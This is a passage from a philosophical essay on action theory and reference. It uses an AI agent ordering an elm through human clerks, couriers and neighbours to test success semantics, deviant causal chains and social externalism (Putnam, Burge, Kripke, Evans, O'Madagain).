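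Bishop's own explanation was control. Someone who reaches for a cup keeps adjusting the movement as information comes back from the arm. In the assistant's case this information returns to the patient, but in Peacocke's case it stops at the neurophysiologist. Bishop therefore proposed that a person performs a basic intentional action if and only if:

- the person has a basic intention to do it;
- the intention causes the matching behaviour through a process that satisfies the sensitivity condition;
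- any feedback in that process goes back to that person's mind, "if to anyone's".

Aguilar thinks the feedback condition fails. If an assistant can carry signals from the brain to the arm, a neurophysiologist can carry them from the arm to the brain by telling the patient what he learns. The patient and the neurophysiologist then both have the feedback, but she still doesn't seem to be moving her own arm. Aguilar also imagines a patient who watches her movements through mirrors and fake images. She receives visual information the whole time, but her movements may match her intentions only by accident. Bishop could require the information to come from the movement itself, but Aguilar expects that requirement to run into familiar problems about knowledge and information.

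On RentAHuman, agents normally get feedback through the second person, since workers usually report on their own tasks. Photographs of an elm in a different garden would have the same effect as Aguilar's fake images.

*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) uses cases like Peacocke's in the debate about free will. Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who press a button that makes Professor Plum reason more selfishly, which guarantees that he will decide to kill Ms White. Pereboom thinks that Plum acts but isn't free, and that the same is true of anyone whose decisions have causes beyond their control. Buckareff replies that Plum doesn't even perform the act of deciding, because the process runs through the intentions of people with the power to guarantee its result. A device that carries out someone's intentions only when they suit the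 device's designer would have the same effect.

Buckareff allows an exception. If the neuroscientists had pledged to help Plum achieve whatever he wanted, they would resemble a reliable prosthesis and would share responsibility with him. Buckareff's criterion is whose goals guide the process. The clerk has goals too, such as keeping the job, but they normally lead the clerk to send what the customer ordered. A clerk who uses every order to get rid of surplus stock is more like neuroscientists who made no such pledge. If the surplus that week is elms, a householder who ordered an elm gets one only because the clerk's purpose happened to match the order.

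### Is the worker a limb?

In all these cases, the second person comes between someone's intention and that person's own movement or decision. Aguilar separates them from ordinary dealings between people, where one person's basic action (one not done by doing something else, such as raising an arm) leads to another person's basic action. The agent's basic act, if it has any, is sending the message, which is over before the clerk reads it. Peacocke's ban concerns how an intention produces a basic act, so it doesn't obviously apply to what the clerk does next.

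Events can still take a strange course after the message is sent. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* discusses a sniper whose bullet misses but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The sniper intentionally shot at the victim but didn't intentionally kill him. An order could go astray in a similar way. If the clerk deleted it as spam and the householder's aunt turned up with an elm the next day, the householder would have her tree, but not because of the order.

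However, an outcome doesn't deviate from a plan just because the plan left some details open. Keil compares plans with novels, which leave some facts about their characters open. The order doesn't specify which sapling to send, so a clerk who takes the third from the left fills a gap in the plan without departing from it. For harder cases, Keil adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the person would have gone ahead in the same way if she had known what was going to happen. A footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper on its way into the net would still have taken the shot. Someone whose elm arrived by a longer road would presumably still have ordered it.

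Engineers can make it hard to see where the agent's own act ends. Suppose a platform offers a software call for planting trees, with one field for the species and one for the address, and returns a result when a worker has done the job. In the agent's record, this call looks much like one that deletes a file. A programmer might treat planting as something the agent can simply do, as a person can simply raise an arm. The worker would then be like one of the agent's limbs, and Peacocke's ban would seem to apply after all.

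It depends on what the worker does. If the worker reads the task and decides whether to accept it, the call was only a message in a fixed format, and the planting is still another person's later act. If the worker has promised to carry out every call as written, the worker resembles Bishop's assistant or Buckareff's helpful neuroscientists, who don't deprive anyone of an action. But the worker has to know what an elm is, while the assistant needn't know what the patient is trying to do, and this difference matters for reference.

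A closer match to the neurophysiologist would be a clerk who could read the agent's working notes. Suppose the agent writes "order an elm for 14 Mill Road" in its notes, and the clerk reads this and sends an elm before any message goes out. The agent hasn't ordered an elm. But the clerk knew from the word "elm" which tree to send, just as the neurophysiologist could match the patient's intention only because the patient intended something in particular. In both cases the second person's intervention means that the first hasn't acted, but it is hard to see why it should also remove the reference.

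A defender of success semantics might answer that the patient's intentions got their content from earlier occasions, when she moved her arm without help. A purely software agent has no such history with trees, because somebody else did the digging whenever one of its requests led to a planting. If success connects its word "elm" with elms, that success has to come through other people, and it matters whether a difference in the agent's words makes a difference to what gets planted.

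### Changing "elm" to "beech"

One test of the link is sensitivity, meaning whether the outcome would change if the agent's words did. Suppose the agent had ordered a beech instead of an elm and everything else had stayed the same. At an ordinary nursery, the clerk would go to a different row, the courier would plant a beech, and the neighbour would write that the beech is in, so the kind of tree depends on the agent's word. If the nursery stocks only elms and the clerk sends one whatever the customer asks for, the original order still succeeds, but an order for a beech also brings an elm, so the word makes no difference. The word also makes no difference if the householder has telephoned the nursery too and the clerk goes by the call, because the kind of tree then depends on the householder's words.

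Each word needs its own check. Replacing "elm" with "beech" doesn't change where the courier drives, and replacing "14" with "16" doesn't change which sapling the clerk picks. If the courier always delivered to the same house, the address would have no effect on where the sapling went, but "elm" could still affect which sapling the clerk picked.

Keil doubts that Bishop's version of the condition can help the causal theory of action. Judging what would have happened with a different intention requires knowledge that a person doesn't have when deciding what to do, but the theory defines intentional action by the mental states that come before it. This is less of a problem for reference, since the outcome can depend on a word whether or not anybody knows it does. In the nursery's case, one could also find out by ordering a beech.

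Even if outcomes vary reliably with an agent's words, that doesn't prove that "elm" refers to elms. If a nursery has swapped two labels, orders for elms bring hornbeams and orders for hornbeams bring elms, but the outcomes still vary with the words just as reliably. This shows that the difference between one word and another can survive a person's choice in the middle of the chain, but it doesn't show which outcomes count as successes.

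The test also assumes that there is an answer to what the clerk would have done, and one might object that free choices are too irregular for that. Honoré's entry reports a similar objection to a theory of legal causation on which a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Applying the theory requires generalisations about which conditions lead to which outcomes, and critics say that human decisions don't fit settled patterns.

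But a pattern can have exceptions and still support dependence. Steward notes that Hart and Honoré were content with rough generalisations, and Keil thinks that regularities that sometimes fail are enough for people to form intentions and carry them out. Suppose 95 out of 100 orders for an elm bring an elm, and 2 out of 100 orders for a beech do. Nobody can be certain what the clerk will do with the next order, but writing "elm" instead of "beech" raises the chance of an elm from 2% to 95%.

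Real figures would vary with the arrangement. A nursery clerk has a stock list and an employer, and Andon Labs kept Anthropic's office shop supplied for about a month. But a stranger who answers an online posting might take the money and send an old photograph, whichever tree the posting named. That would bring the two percentages closer together and weaken the connection between the word and the tree. Refusals do less harm to Blackburn's account, which covers only successes. If a clerk turns down half the orders for elms and fills the rest correctly, elms still help to explain the successes.

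Freedom of choice can even make an outcome more sensitive to the message. A machine that releases the next sapling on a belt does so regardless of what was ordered. A clerk can adjust to "a beech", "a smaller elm" or "an elm, but not before March", because the clerk understands the words and can choose accordingly. If the agent sent the same order to a nursery where nobody could read English, no tree would arrive.

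## Is the agent's message about the distant thing or about the people who handle it?

An AI agent's order for an elm fails if nobody at the nursery can read it or if the nursery has no elms. On Blackburn's Fundamental Schema, a word refers to whatever typically helps to explain the success of actions based on it. The clerk who reads the order and the tree both help to explain why the order succeeds, so the schema, taken literally, seems to allow that the agent's word "elm" refers to the clerk. The theory has to be able to rule out this unacceptable result.

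Perception raises a similar problem. A cow causes a pattern on someone's retina, and the pattern causes a thought. Why is the thought about the cow rather than the pattern, which is a closer cause? Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, calls this the problem of distal content, where "distal" means further away along the causal chain. In the elm order, the chain runs in the other direction, from the agent's word out into the world, and it passes through people.

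### Three factors in every success

Some invented figures make the problem easier to see. Suppose the nursery has elms in stock for 90% of the orders it receives. When it has them, the clerk picks an elm 95% of the time and otherwise picks a hornbeam. The courier plants the sapling at the right address 98% of the time. An order succeeds if the householder ends up with an elm at 14 Mill Road. If these chances are independent of one another, the chance of success is

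0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84.

Without elms, the first number is 0 and so is the result. But the result is also 0 if there is no clerk to pick the sapling, or no courier to plant it. It doesn't help to look only at the successes, as Blackburn does, because in every successful order there was an elm in stock, the clerk picked it and the courier found the house.

The size of each contribution doesn't show what "elm" refers to either. If the nursery never ran out of elms, orders would succeed 93% of the time, and if the clerk never made a mistake, 88% of the time. The stock matters more than the clerk here only because the nursery runs out more often than the clerk picks the wrong tree. With a better-stocked nursery and a careless clerk, the clerk would matter more, but "elm" would presumably still mean the same thing.

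One could try to exclude the clerk by subtracting whatever orders for other trees also need, since the same clerk handles hornbeams. González de Prado Salas discusses a general method of this kind, which Brandom had suggested, and objects that it removes too much because the contents of different beliefs overlap. Orders for elms and hornbeams both need a living tree, so the subtraction would also remove from "elm" the information that an elm is a tree. The method also fails to remove a specialist who handles only elms.

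The elm is part of what success means here, while the clerk is only a means to it, since the householder could get her elm without the clerk, for example from an aunt. But this explanation again relies on a wish that is already about elms. It would be better to find the difference in the pattern of successes itself.

### Ordering from somebody else

A natural way to show it is to change the people. Suppose the agent orders elms from nurseries in Leeds, Kent and Utrecht, each with its own clerk and courier. The condition for the success of order number i is then

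Sᵢ = E ∧ Kᵢ ∧ Dᵢ,

where E is the availability of elms, Kᵢ is that clerk's picking one and Dᵢ is that courier's delivering it. The clerk in Leeds appears in some of these conditions and not in others, and so does every other clerk and courier. Only E appears in all of them. Nanay describes the same method for separating a belief from its companions, and here clerks and couriers take the place of the companion beliefs.

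According to Garson, the philosopher Fred Dretske applied this idea to perception in 1986. Suppose that seeing or hearing a rattlesnake puts an animal in the same internal state. The state can't be about the image on the retina in particular, because the sound also produces that state, and it can't be about the sound for the same reason. The snake is the only choice that isn't arbitrary. Dretske's intermediaries come between the thing and the animal's representation of it, while the clerk comes between the word and the thing. The reasoning still applies, since it only requires that the thing stays the same while the route changes.

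Someone could answer that "elm" refers to the clerk in Leeds or the clerk in Kent or the clerk in Utrecht, since one of them is involved in every success. Dretske replied to the corresponding claim about perception by pointing out that some animals can learn new signs. A kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound may also come to recognise them by smell, so no fixed list of signs gives the content of its internal state. An agent that can search the web for suppliers can likewise add to the list of clerks.

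Peter Schulte, whose theory Garson criticises, deals with such lists by taking the content to be the least disjunctive candidate, the one least like "this or that or the other". That rule would also favour elms. Garson thinks it ad hoc because it only stipulates the desired result, whereas Dretske points to something that certain animals can actually do. If the agent really can take its order elsewhere, that ability likewise supports elms over the list of clerks.

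A rival that is harder to rule out is a single condition rather than a list. All these orders need somebody who can tell an elm from other trees. Changing the nursery doesn't remove this condition. Even if a machine fetched the saplings by barcode, somebody who knew elms would have had to attach the barcodes. No order from an agent without a body succeeds unless such a person is somewhere in the chain.

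These people are useful to the order because they can pick out elms, so explaining their contribution means mentioning elms, but we can explain what an elm contributes to the householder's garden without mentioning clerks. This difference between the two conditions gives some reason to think the message is about the tree, though a defender of the deference account can reply that the agent's word is connected with elms only through the people who can pick them out.

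### An agent with one clerk

Varying the people who handle an order can't settle what the agent's message is about if there is nobody else to order from. Dretske conceded that when a simple organism has only one mechanism for detecting something, there is no principled way to decide whether the mechanism's signal is about the distant thing or about what happens along the way. Garson's examples are a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet and a worm that detects light with one cluster of cells. An agent whose software lets it write to only one nursery, with one clerk, seems to be in the same position. The model that ran Anthropic's office shop was close to it, since all its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs.

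Blackburn's rule counts possible actions as well as actual ones, so we can ask what would happen if the nursery hired a new clerk. Adding possible actions caused trouble in the case of the eleventh-century carpenter because the theory had no rule for which ones to add. Here, a fairly natural rule is to keep the message the same and change only who receives it, which doesn't require the agent to be able to do anything new. An order for "an elm sapling" would work with almost any clerk who reads English, and those imagined successes again have the elm in common.

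The result is different for a message that only one person can interpret. Suppose the agent has bought so many elms from this clerk that it now writes "the usual, please". A new clerk wouldn't know what to send, because the message works only if the clerk remembers the earlier orders. "The usual" still doesn't refer to the clerk, but comparing successes can't show that.

### A tree that passes for an elm

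Suppose the people do vary, and every success involves an elm. In every success, the householder also accepts the tree as an elm. So perhaps the agent's word "elm" refers to whatever the householder accepts as an elm.

This reading fits the way software usually measures success. A platform marks a task as complete when the customer approves it or doesn't complain. Of 1,000 orders at the invented nursery, about 838 end with an elm in the garden and about 44 with a hornbeam. If half the householders who get a hornbeam don't notice, the platform records 860 successes, made up of 838 elms and 22 hornbeams. Since 97% of the successes involve real elms, the orders "typically" succeed partly because of something about elms, as Blackburn requires. But all 860 involve a tree that the customer accepted, so the rival reading fits them at least as well.

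Finding more nurseries wouldn't help, because each new clerk would sometimes send a hornbeam and some customers would still accept it. Garson discusses a similarly structured case that Schulte invented. Certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. Is the toad's internal state about something red or something rich in potassium? Other philosophers had called such cases the "far-out" version of the problem of distal content, because potassium lies further back in the causal chain than the colour. Garson replies that it is a different problem, since both sides agree that the state is about the insect and disagree about which property of the insect it represents.

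Both readings likewise agree that "elm" applies to the householder's tree and not to the clerk or the courier. They disagree about whether it applies because the tree is an elm or because the customer takes it for one. For the toad, Schulte would choose the more immediate cause, the colour. By analogy, one might choose being an elm as the property nearer to the message, since it comes before being accepted as one. Garson finds Schulte's solution plausible, but for the elm order it amounts to a convention about where to stop in the chain of causes.

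The two readings are easier to tell apart when the householder is mistaken. Suppose she accepts a hornbeam as an elm, and a year later a visitor tells her what it is. If "elm" refers to whatever the customer accepts, the order succeeded when she accepted the tree and went wrong only when the visitor spoke. If it refers to elms, the order had failed from the start and nobody knew. People treat such discoveries in the second way. The householder would say she had never got her elm, and the nursery would apologise for sending the wrong tree a year ago. Likewise, if she sends back a real elm because she thinks elms have needles, the nursery has no reason to think it sent the wrong tree.

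A defender of the acceptance reading could answer that this is only what people say, and that the agent learns nothing from it if its task ended with the customer's approval. A better test is a purpose that approval can't satisfy, such as feeding the caterpillars of the white-letter hairstreak, a European butterfly, which eat elm. If a conservation group asks the agent for elms for these butterflies and gets hornbeams, the caterpillars will starve even if everyone in the group likes the trees. Dokic and Engel take a belief's truth condition to be whatever secures success for every goal it might serve, and customer acceptance doesn't secure the goal of feeding the caterpillars. An agent that serves many kinds of customers will probably have some goals like this. The two readings are much harder to separate for an agent that only ever tries to get approval, and its developers may have trained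 it on approval alone.

### Mill Lane and Mill Road

The nursery's mistakes so far have caused failures, but the people who handle a message can also prevent them. Suppose the agent writes "14 Mill Lane" by mistake. The courier has delivered to this householder before, knows that she lives on Mill Road, and plants the elm there. This is repair, in which an intermediary corrects a mistake in the message and so produces the right outcome.

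Let r be the share of wrong addresses that couriers repair, and consider only orders for which the clerk has sent an elm. If the address is right, the delivery succeeds with probability 0.98. If it is wrong, the courier has to repair it and then make the delivery, so the probability is 0.98 × r. The difference that a true address makes is therefore

0.98 − 0.98r = 0.98 × (1 − r).

| Share of wrong addresses repaired (r) | Success with the right address | Success with a wrong address | Difference |
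|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.784 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

When r is 1, the order's outcome doesn't depend on whether the agent writes the right street, so its success is no evidence of which address the agent wrote. The same would be true of the word "elm" if clerks always worked out which tree a customer needed and ignored the name in the order.

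Repair threatens the claim that success requires truth, but not the converse claim that true beliefs lead to success, since the right address still works. Blackburn needs something like the first claim. As González de Prado Salas explains Blackburn's view, truth is a necessary condition of non-accidental success.

Blackburn couldn't dismiss repaired orders as accidents. The traveller whose fast watch got him to his train was lucky, since he would miss the next one if somebody corrected the watch. The courier, however, goes to Mill Road because she knows the householder lives there and wants the householder to get the tree. She would do the same next week, and she would also correct "Mill Street" or "Mill Close". The order succeeds reliably, but not because what the agent wrote is true.

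Taken literally, the schema gives an odd result here. Suppose the agent always writes "Mill Lane" for this householder, and the trees always reach her. Each success depends on the fact that she lives on Mill Road, and on no fact about Mill Lane, so "Mill Lane" in the agent's messages would refer to Mill Road. This result mostly disappears if the agent also has customers who live on Mill Lane, because the courier takes their trees to Mill Lane, and those deliveries succeed because of a fact about Mill Lane. If the agent has only this one customer, it is harder to say why the phrase isn't its private name for Mill Road.

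Whyte, and Dokic and Engel in their book on Ramsey, have another reply to successes based on false beliefs. They hold that a single action can succeed even if the belief behind it is false, but that all the possible actions based on a belief succeed only if it is true. Someone who wrongly thinks the householder lives on Mill Lane may get a tree to her through a helpful courier, but may also send a plumber to the wrong street or look up the wrong bus stop. González de Prado Salas mentions this reply in a note and sets it aside, because his own target is the claim that truth is enough for success.

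The figures support this reply if the repairs are independent of one another. Suppose the agent uses the address for ten errands, each handled by a different person who corrects a wrong address 80% of the time. Each errand has a 0.98 chance of success once the address is right. If the agent has the right address, all ten errands succeed about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). If it has the wrong one, they all succeed about 9% of the time (0.784¹⁰). That is a difference of 73 percentage points, compared with 20 for a single delivery.

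But the repairs may not be independent. If the same courier runs all ten errands and knows the householder, she will correct the address every time. The same would happen in a small town where everybody knows the householder. Defenders of the reply would then have to include possible errands outside the town, which again raises the question of which possible actions to include. The agent may also take actions that don't go through other people, which would help the defenders. If it asks a mapping program for the travel time to Mill Lane, nobody will correct the street, and it will get the time for the wrong journey.

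A successful delivery doesn't show whether the courier repaired the address. If she thinks "Mill Lane" is another name for Mill Road, she isn't correcting anything when she goes to Mill Road. She repairs the address only if she understands "Mill Lane" as the name of a different street and sees that the agent has made a mistake. Her behaviour on this one delivery is the same in both cases, so the difference lies in how she understands the words.

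Ruth Millikan's theory, which Dokic and Engel describe, offers another way to distinguish the two cases. She holds that a representation's content depends on the conditions under which its consumer, the part of the system that uses it, does what it was selected to do. These needn't be the usual conditions. If the courier counts as the consumer of an address, one could argue that people kept writing addresses because letters reached the places written on them. Repair would then depart from the way addresses are meant to work, however common it became, and "Mill Lane" would have its ordinary referent even when r is 1. However, Millikan's consumer belongs to the same cognitive system as the representation, and the courier doesn't belong to the agent. The history that fixes the reference is also a history of people writing to one another, and it began long before the agent sent its first order.

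### What the neighbour adds

When the courier has finished, the neighbour writes to the agent that the elm is in. The order has already succeeded or failed by then, so on the Fundamental Schema her message can't change what "elm" referred to in the order, though it does change what the agent has reason to believe.

The person in Dokic and Engel's example learns by lifting the glass that nothing went wrong. An agent that has sent an order has no comparable experience. Its records contain the same sent message whether the courier planted an elm, a hornbeam or nothing, so any evidence of what the courier did has to come from somebody else.

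How much the neighbour adds depends on what she can distinguish. Of the 1,000 invented orders, about 838 end with an elm in the garden, 44 with a hornbeam and 118 with no tree at the address.

- If the reporter confirms every order without looking, the chance that there is an elm stays at 84%. A worker whose pay depends on the confirmation may come close to this.
- If she checks that there is a new tree but can't tell an elm from a hornbeam, she confirms 882 orders, and 838 of them brought elms. The chance rises to 95%.
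- If she knows trees and only confirms elms, the chance is 100%.

The 95% is the clerk's own accuracy. The neighbour's look at the garden rules out an empty nursery and a lost courier, but the agent still depends entirely on the clerk for the kind of tree. The word "elm" in her message makes it look as though she has checked that too, but she may have copied it from the agent's question, "Has the elm arrived?" It would be better to ask her whether the two halves of each leaf meet the stalk at the same point, since they usually don't on an elm. She can answer that even if she has never heard of a hornbeam.

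Reports can also affect what the agent does next. If it learns that the Leeds nursery sent a hornbeam, it can complain, add the botanical name to its next order or go to Kent instead. The trees then influence the agent's messages as well as being influenced by them. Like the thought about the cow, the agent's record "elm planted at 14 Mill Road" is now an effect of something in the garden, so we can ask again whether it is about the tree or about the neighbour's email.

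Dretske would look for several routes to the record. If the householder's photograph, the courier's receipt and the neighbour's email can each lead to the same record, the record isn't about any one of them. Karen Neander, whom Garson also discusses, has a test that works with only one route. The neighbour's email carries information about the planting, but the planting doesn't carry information about the email, since neighbours often don't write. Neander would therefore choose the planting. But Schulte's potassium example shows that the test can pick out something further back in the chain than intended. Here, an elm in the garden also carries the information that some nursery had one to sell.

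Even if the record is about the tree, its connection with elms in particular may be weak. A neighbour who can't tell elms from hornbeams would send the same email about either. Her email connects the record with a newly planted tree. The connection with elms comes from the clerk's choice in the nursery, which neither she nor the agent saw.

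## How can a speaker borrow reference from other people?

People often use words for things they couldn't identify themselves. The neighbour who can't tell an elm from a hornbeam can still write that the elm is in, and her message is false if the tree is a hornbeam. It could hardly be false unless her word "elm" referred to elms, yet nothing she knows about trees connects the word with elms rather than hornbeams. According to social externalism, what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on how others in the community use words.

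### Elms, gold and arthritis

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He could have said only that each is a common deciduous tree. Still, his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. He used the example against two assumptions he found in most earlier theories. One is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that the meaning determines the word's extension, the set of things it is true of. If both were right, a word would have to apply to the same things for any two people in the same psychological state.

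Putnam used a thought experiment to argue that a difference in his state of mind can't explain why his word "elm" refers to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours except that the words "elm" and "beech" are swapped. A molecule-for-molecule copy of Putnam lives there and thinks the same sentences in the same words, but when the copy says "elm", he is talking about beeches. Since nothing inside the two men differs, the difference in what they refer to must come from outside them.

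Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people care whether a ring is really gold, but few can test it, and not even every jeweller needs to. The rest rely on those who can. Philosophers used to expect a single speaker who understands "gold" to have, among other things, a way of recognising it. Putnam held that the community as a whole has everything they expected, but no member needs to have all of it. He didn't think every word works this way (his exception was "chair"), but he conjectured that every linguistic community has some that do. He compared these words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, whereas one person can use a hammer.

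Experts can fix what a word refers to for other speakers only if those speakers defer to them, as Engelhardt (2019) points out in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* (a "DoLL" is a division of linguistic labour). If English speakers systematically deferred to people who applied "elm" and "beech" to the same trees, the two words would presumably have the same extension, even if many botanists knew better. Engelhardt adds that speakers don't always defer to whoever knows most, since whose use counts can depend on social rank.

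Putnam's speaker knows too little about elms, but *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who has a mistaken belief about arthritis. He has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and believes many true things about it, but he tells his doctor he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this can't be right, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

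Burge next imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his sensations and the words he hears and speaks are the same up to the moment he reports his fear. But in this community, doctors use "arthritis" for other ailments too, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define it that way. In this case the man doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, because he has never acquired the notion of arthritis. Burge concludes that the contents of the man's thoughts differ between the two cases, although everything about him apart from his community is the same.

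In the first case, the patient took the doctor to have corrected a mistake about his leg. If he had instead had a private notion of arthritis that covered thighs, his fear would have been justified by his own standards, and he ought to have told the doctor that they were using the word differently. His acceptance of the correction is evidence of which standard he was already using, but it doesn't create that standard. Burge remarks that the patient could have dropped dead as soon as he reported his fear, before the doctor said anything, and the contents of his thoughts would still have differed between the two communities.

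### How a name survives its first users

Saul Kripke described another way of depending on others, mainly for proper names. Sider, in *Kripke's theory of reference*, divides his account into a baptism and a chain. At the baptism, someone attaches a name to a thing by pointing at it or describing it. A description used this way picks out the thing but doesn't become the name's meaning. Other people then learn the name from the first users and pass it on. Kripke requires each new speaker to intend to use the name with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't have this intention, so her "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor.

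*The Links of Causal Chains* (Kamp 2022) describes the same structure as a changing group of speakers. The group consists of those who took part in the naming, whom Kamp calls the "baptismal core", and everyone connected to them by a chain of transfers. Members die and others join, while the reference in principle stays the same. Unlike Putnam's gold wearers, the latest speakers don't need a living expert to turn to. For example, people today can refer to Napoleon, though nobody alive ever met him, because the chain leads back to him.

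In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into "producers" and "consumers". Producers know the bearer and know that the name is his. Their dealings with him keep the name attached to him and supply new information about him. Consumers have only picked up the name from others, so they can repeat what they have heard but can't add anything from their own acquaintance with him. A producer need not have been present when the bearer was named, since someone who first meets him when he is forty and learns his name becomes a producer too.

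The difference shows when a name comes to refer to something else. In Evans's best-known example, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island. He presumably meant to use the name as his informants did, so he satisfied Kripke's condition, but it now refers to the island. Evans's distinction can explain this, because people who dealt with the island under that name became the name's producers, and later speakers relied on them.

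*The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* traces a deeper disagreement between Evans and Putnam to what Evans called Russell's principle, that nobody can think about a thing without being able to tell which thing it is. The essay reports that Evans accepted a generalised form of the principle and Putnam rejected it. Anyone who accepts it may have to distinguish what a speaker's words are about from what her thoughts are about. On that view, the neighbour's message would be about elms because "elm" is a public word, but she might have no thought about elms in particular.

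### "Whatever the experts call 'elm'"

Most social externalists think she can have such a thought, and they need to explain how. In *Outsourcing Concepts*, O'Madagain describes Ned, who thinks that narcolepsy is a disease of the nose. Ned's ideas don't fit the sleep disorder, so his doctor's knowledge has to determine what his belief is about. O'Madagain calls such a belief deferential, meaning that other people's minds determine the content of some of its terms.

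A common explanation is the metalinguistic account, which O'Madagain attributes to John Searle, David Lewis and others. On this account, Ned's concept is something like "whatever the experts around here mean by 'narcolepsy'". Ned supplies this description, and it ties what his word refers to to the experts' usage. The account also gives the right result for Twin Earth. Putnam and his copy can share the description "whatever the experts around here call 'elm'" but refer to different trees, because the experts around them call different trees elms.

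O'Madagain first objects that the account makes Ned's belief partly about a word. Burge had already noticed that someone in Ned's position may insist that he was thinking about a disease and had no interest in labels. A defender could answer that people don't notice every description they rely on. That answer is less convincing for young children. They can learn that electricity is dangerous, or that the stove runs on gas, before they have any concept of meaning or reference, so they can hardly be relying on a description that contains those concepts.

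The account also makes it hard to explain how Ned and his doctor disagree. They can consider the same thought, that narcolepsy is a disease of the nose, which Ned accepts and the doctor rejects. But if that thought is about whatever the experts mean by "narcolepsy", then the doctor, who is an expert, must be thinking about whatever she herself means by it. O'Madagain finds this absurd.

Another objection relies on a condition that O'Madagain calls Utility, which is that a belief should help people turn their desires into action. Suppose a reliable neighbour who speaks only Uzbek says "Artrit artishok bilan davolash mumkin", which means that artichokes can cure arthritis. A hearer who knows no Uzbek can believe that whatever she said is true, but he doesn't thereby believe that artichokes can cure arthritis, and his belief won't help him if his joints hurt. O'Madagain thinks the metalinguistic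 account can't explain why the hearer lacks the belief about artichokes, because if thinking "whatever the experts mean" is enough to have a thought about narcolepsy, then thinking "whatever she said" should be enough to have a thought about artichokes.

A defender might reply that the hearer could ask a translator, just as Ned could ask his doctor. But Ned already understands more. He knows that narcolepsy is a disease, so he knows what kind of person to ask and when the matter is relevant to him. The hearer can't tell that the sentence has anything to do with his joints. The example shows that a deferring speaker needs some understanding of his own. The metalinguistic account could add this as a condition, but it would still have the problems about children and disagreement.

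### An expert's knowledge as memory

O'Madagain's alternative comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory of the extended mind. In their example, Inga remembers the way to a museum, while Otto looks it up in his notebook. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his memory. O'Madagain argues that the knowledge of what a word refers to can likewise be stored in another person. Ned can think about narcolepsy without thinking about his doctor, just as people remember things without thinking about how their memory works.

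Asking an expert takes time, but O'Madagain argues that this doesn't stop a speaker from relying on one, because people's own concepts often aren't available at once either. Someone can be sure she knows the former name of Tanzania and still need a minute to recall "Tanganyika". Many people could recognise a horse but couldn't describe one well enough to exclude every other animal, yet they can think about horses when none is present. If delay doesn't matter for what people know themselves, it shouldn't matter for what they would have to ask someone else.

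O'Madagain also explains why people would want concepts they only half understand. Delilah, a doctor, and Harriet, a horticulturalist, want to memorise an encyclopaedia of herbal medicine in which every entry links a plant with an illness. Suppose each has room for 100 concepts. If both start at A and learn the plant and the illness in each entry, they learn the same 50 entries. If they start at opposite ends, together they learn 100. If Delilah also learns the plants by name only, and Harriet learns the illnesses by name only, each can learn 100 entries, for 200 in total. This is a simplification, since the names take up some room too. But doctors do something similar when they prescribe medicines that only the pharmacist could recognise.

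The comparison with Otto is weaker when a speaker could ask many different people. Otto carries one particular notebook, but a person who has just learned the word "artichoke" might ask any of thousands of grocers what it refers to, and it would be strange if all of them were already storing part of her belief. O'Madagain's argument about delay doesn't answer this, because it concerns when she gets the knowledge, not whose it is. The claim that a half-understood belief can guide action doesn't require grocers to be part of anyone's mind.

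### Asking for the artichokes

In O'Madagain's main example, a woman with arthritis hears from an English-speaking neighbour that artichokes can cure it. She knows that artichokes are vegetables but couldn't pick one out. She realises they might help her, and since she knows where people sell vegetables, she goes to a grocer and asks which ones are the artichokes. The grocer points to them and she buys some. She knew enough to find the right shop, but she relied on the grocer's knowledge to identify the artichokes.

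The theory of success and the theory of deference both apply to the grocer here. For the woman's plan to succeed, artichokes have to cure arthritis, and the grocer has to point to the right crate. As with the nursery clerks, we can exclude the grocer's part from the belief's content by considering other actions based on the belief, such as asking in a different shop or reading the labels. But on O'Madagain's account, a grocer's ability to recognise artichokes is the kind of knowledge that fixes what her word refers to, so the person who makes her action succeed also has the knowledge that gives her belief its content.

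Her word "artichoke" refers to what people in general use it for, as grocers and gardeners apply it when they are paying attention. The grocer who serves her doesn't decide what she meant. If the grocer is distracted and points to the fennel, she goes home with the wrong vegetable, but her question was still about artichokes and she would be right to complain. The neighbour who told her about the cure doesn't decide it either. Suppose the neighbour has always confused the two vegetables and the cure was really fennel. Like Burge's patient, the neighbour was presumably trying to use the ordinary word, so the neighbour's claim was about artichokes, and it was false.

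### Are experts only instruments?

Jerry Fodor accepted that the content of a thought depends on things outside the thinker, but he denied that deference to experts helps to determine it. Lee (1995) explains his argument in a review of Fodor's *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). In Fodor's theory, a thought gets its content from the information it carries about the world, and that information depends on how the thinker would respond in various possible situations. People can deliberately put themselves in a situation where they will come to believe something only if it is true. Scientists do this when they set up an experiment, and Fodor thought that someone who asks an expert does much the same. He held that deference is only a way of finding things out, and that Putnam was wrong to treat it as part of what gives a word its meaning.

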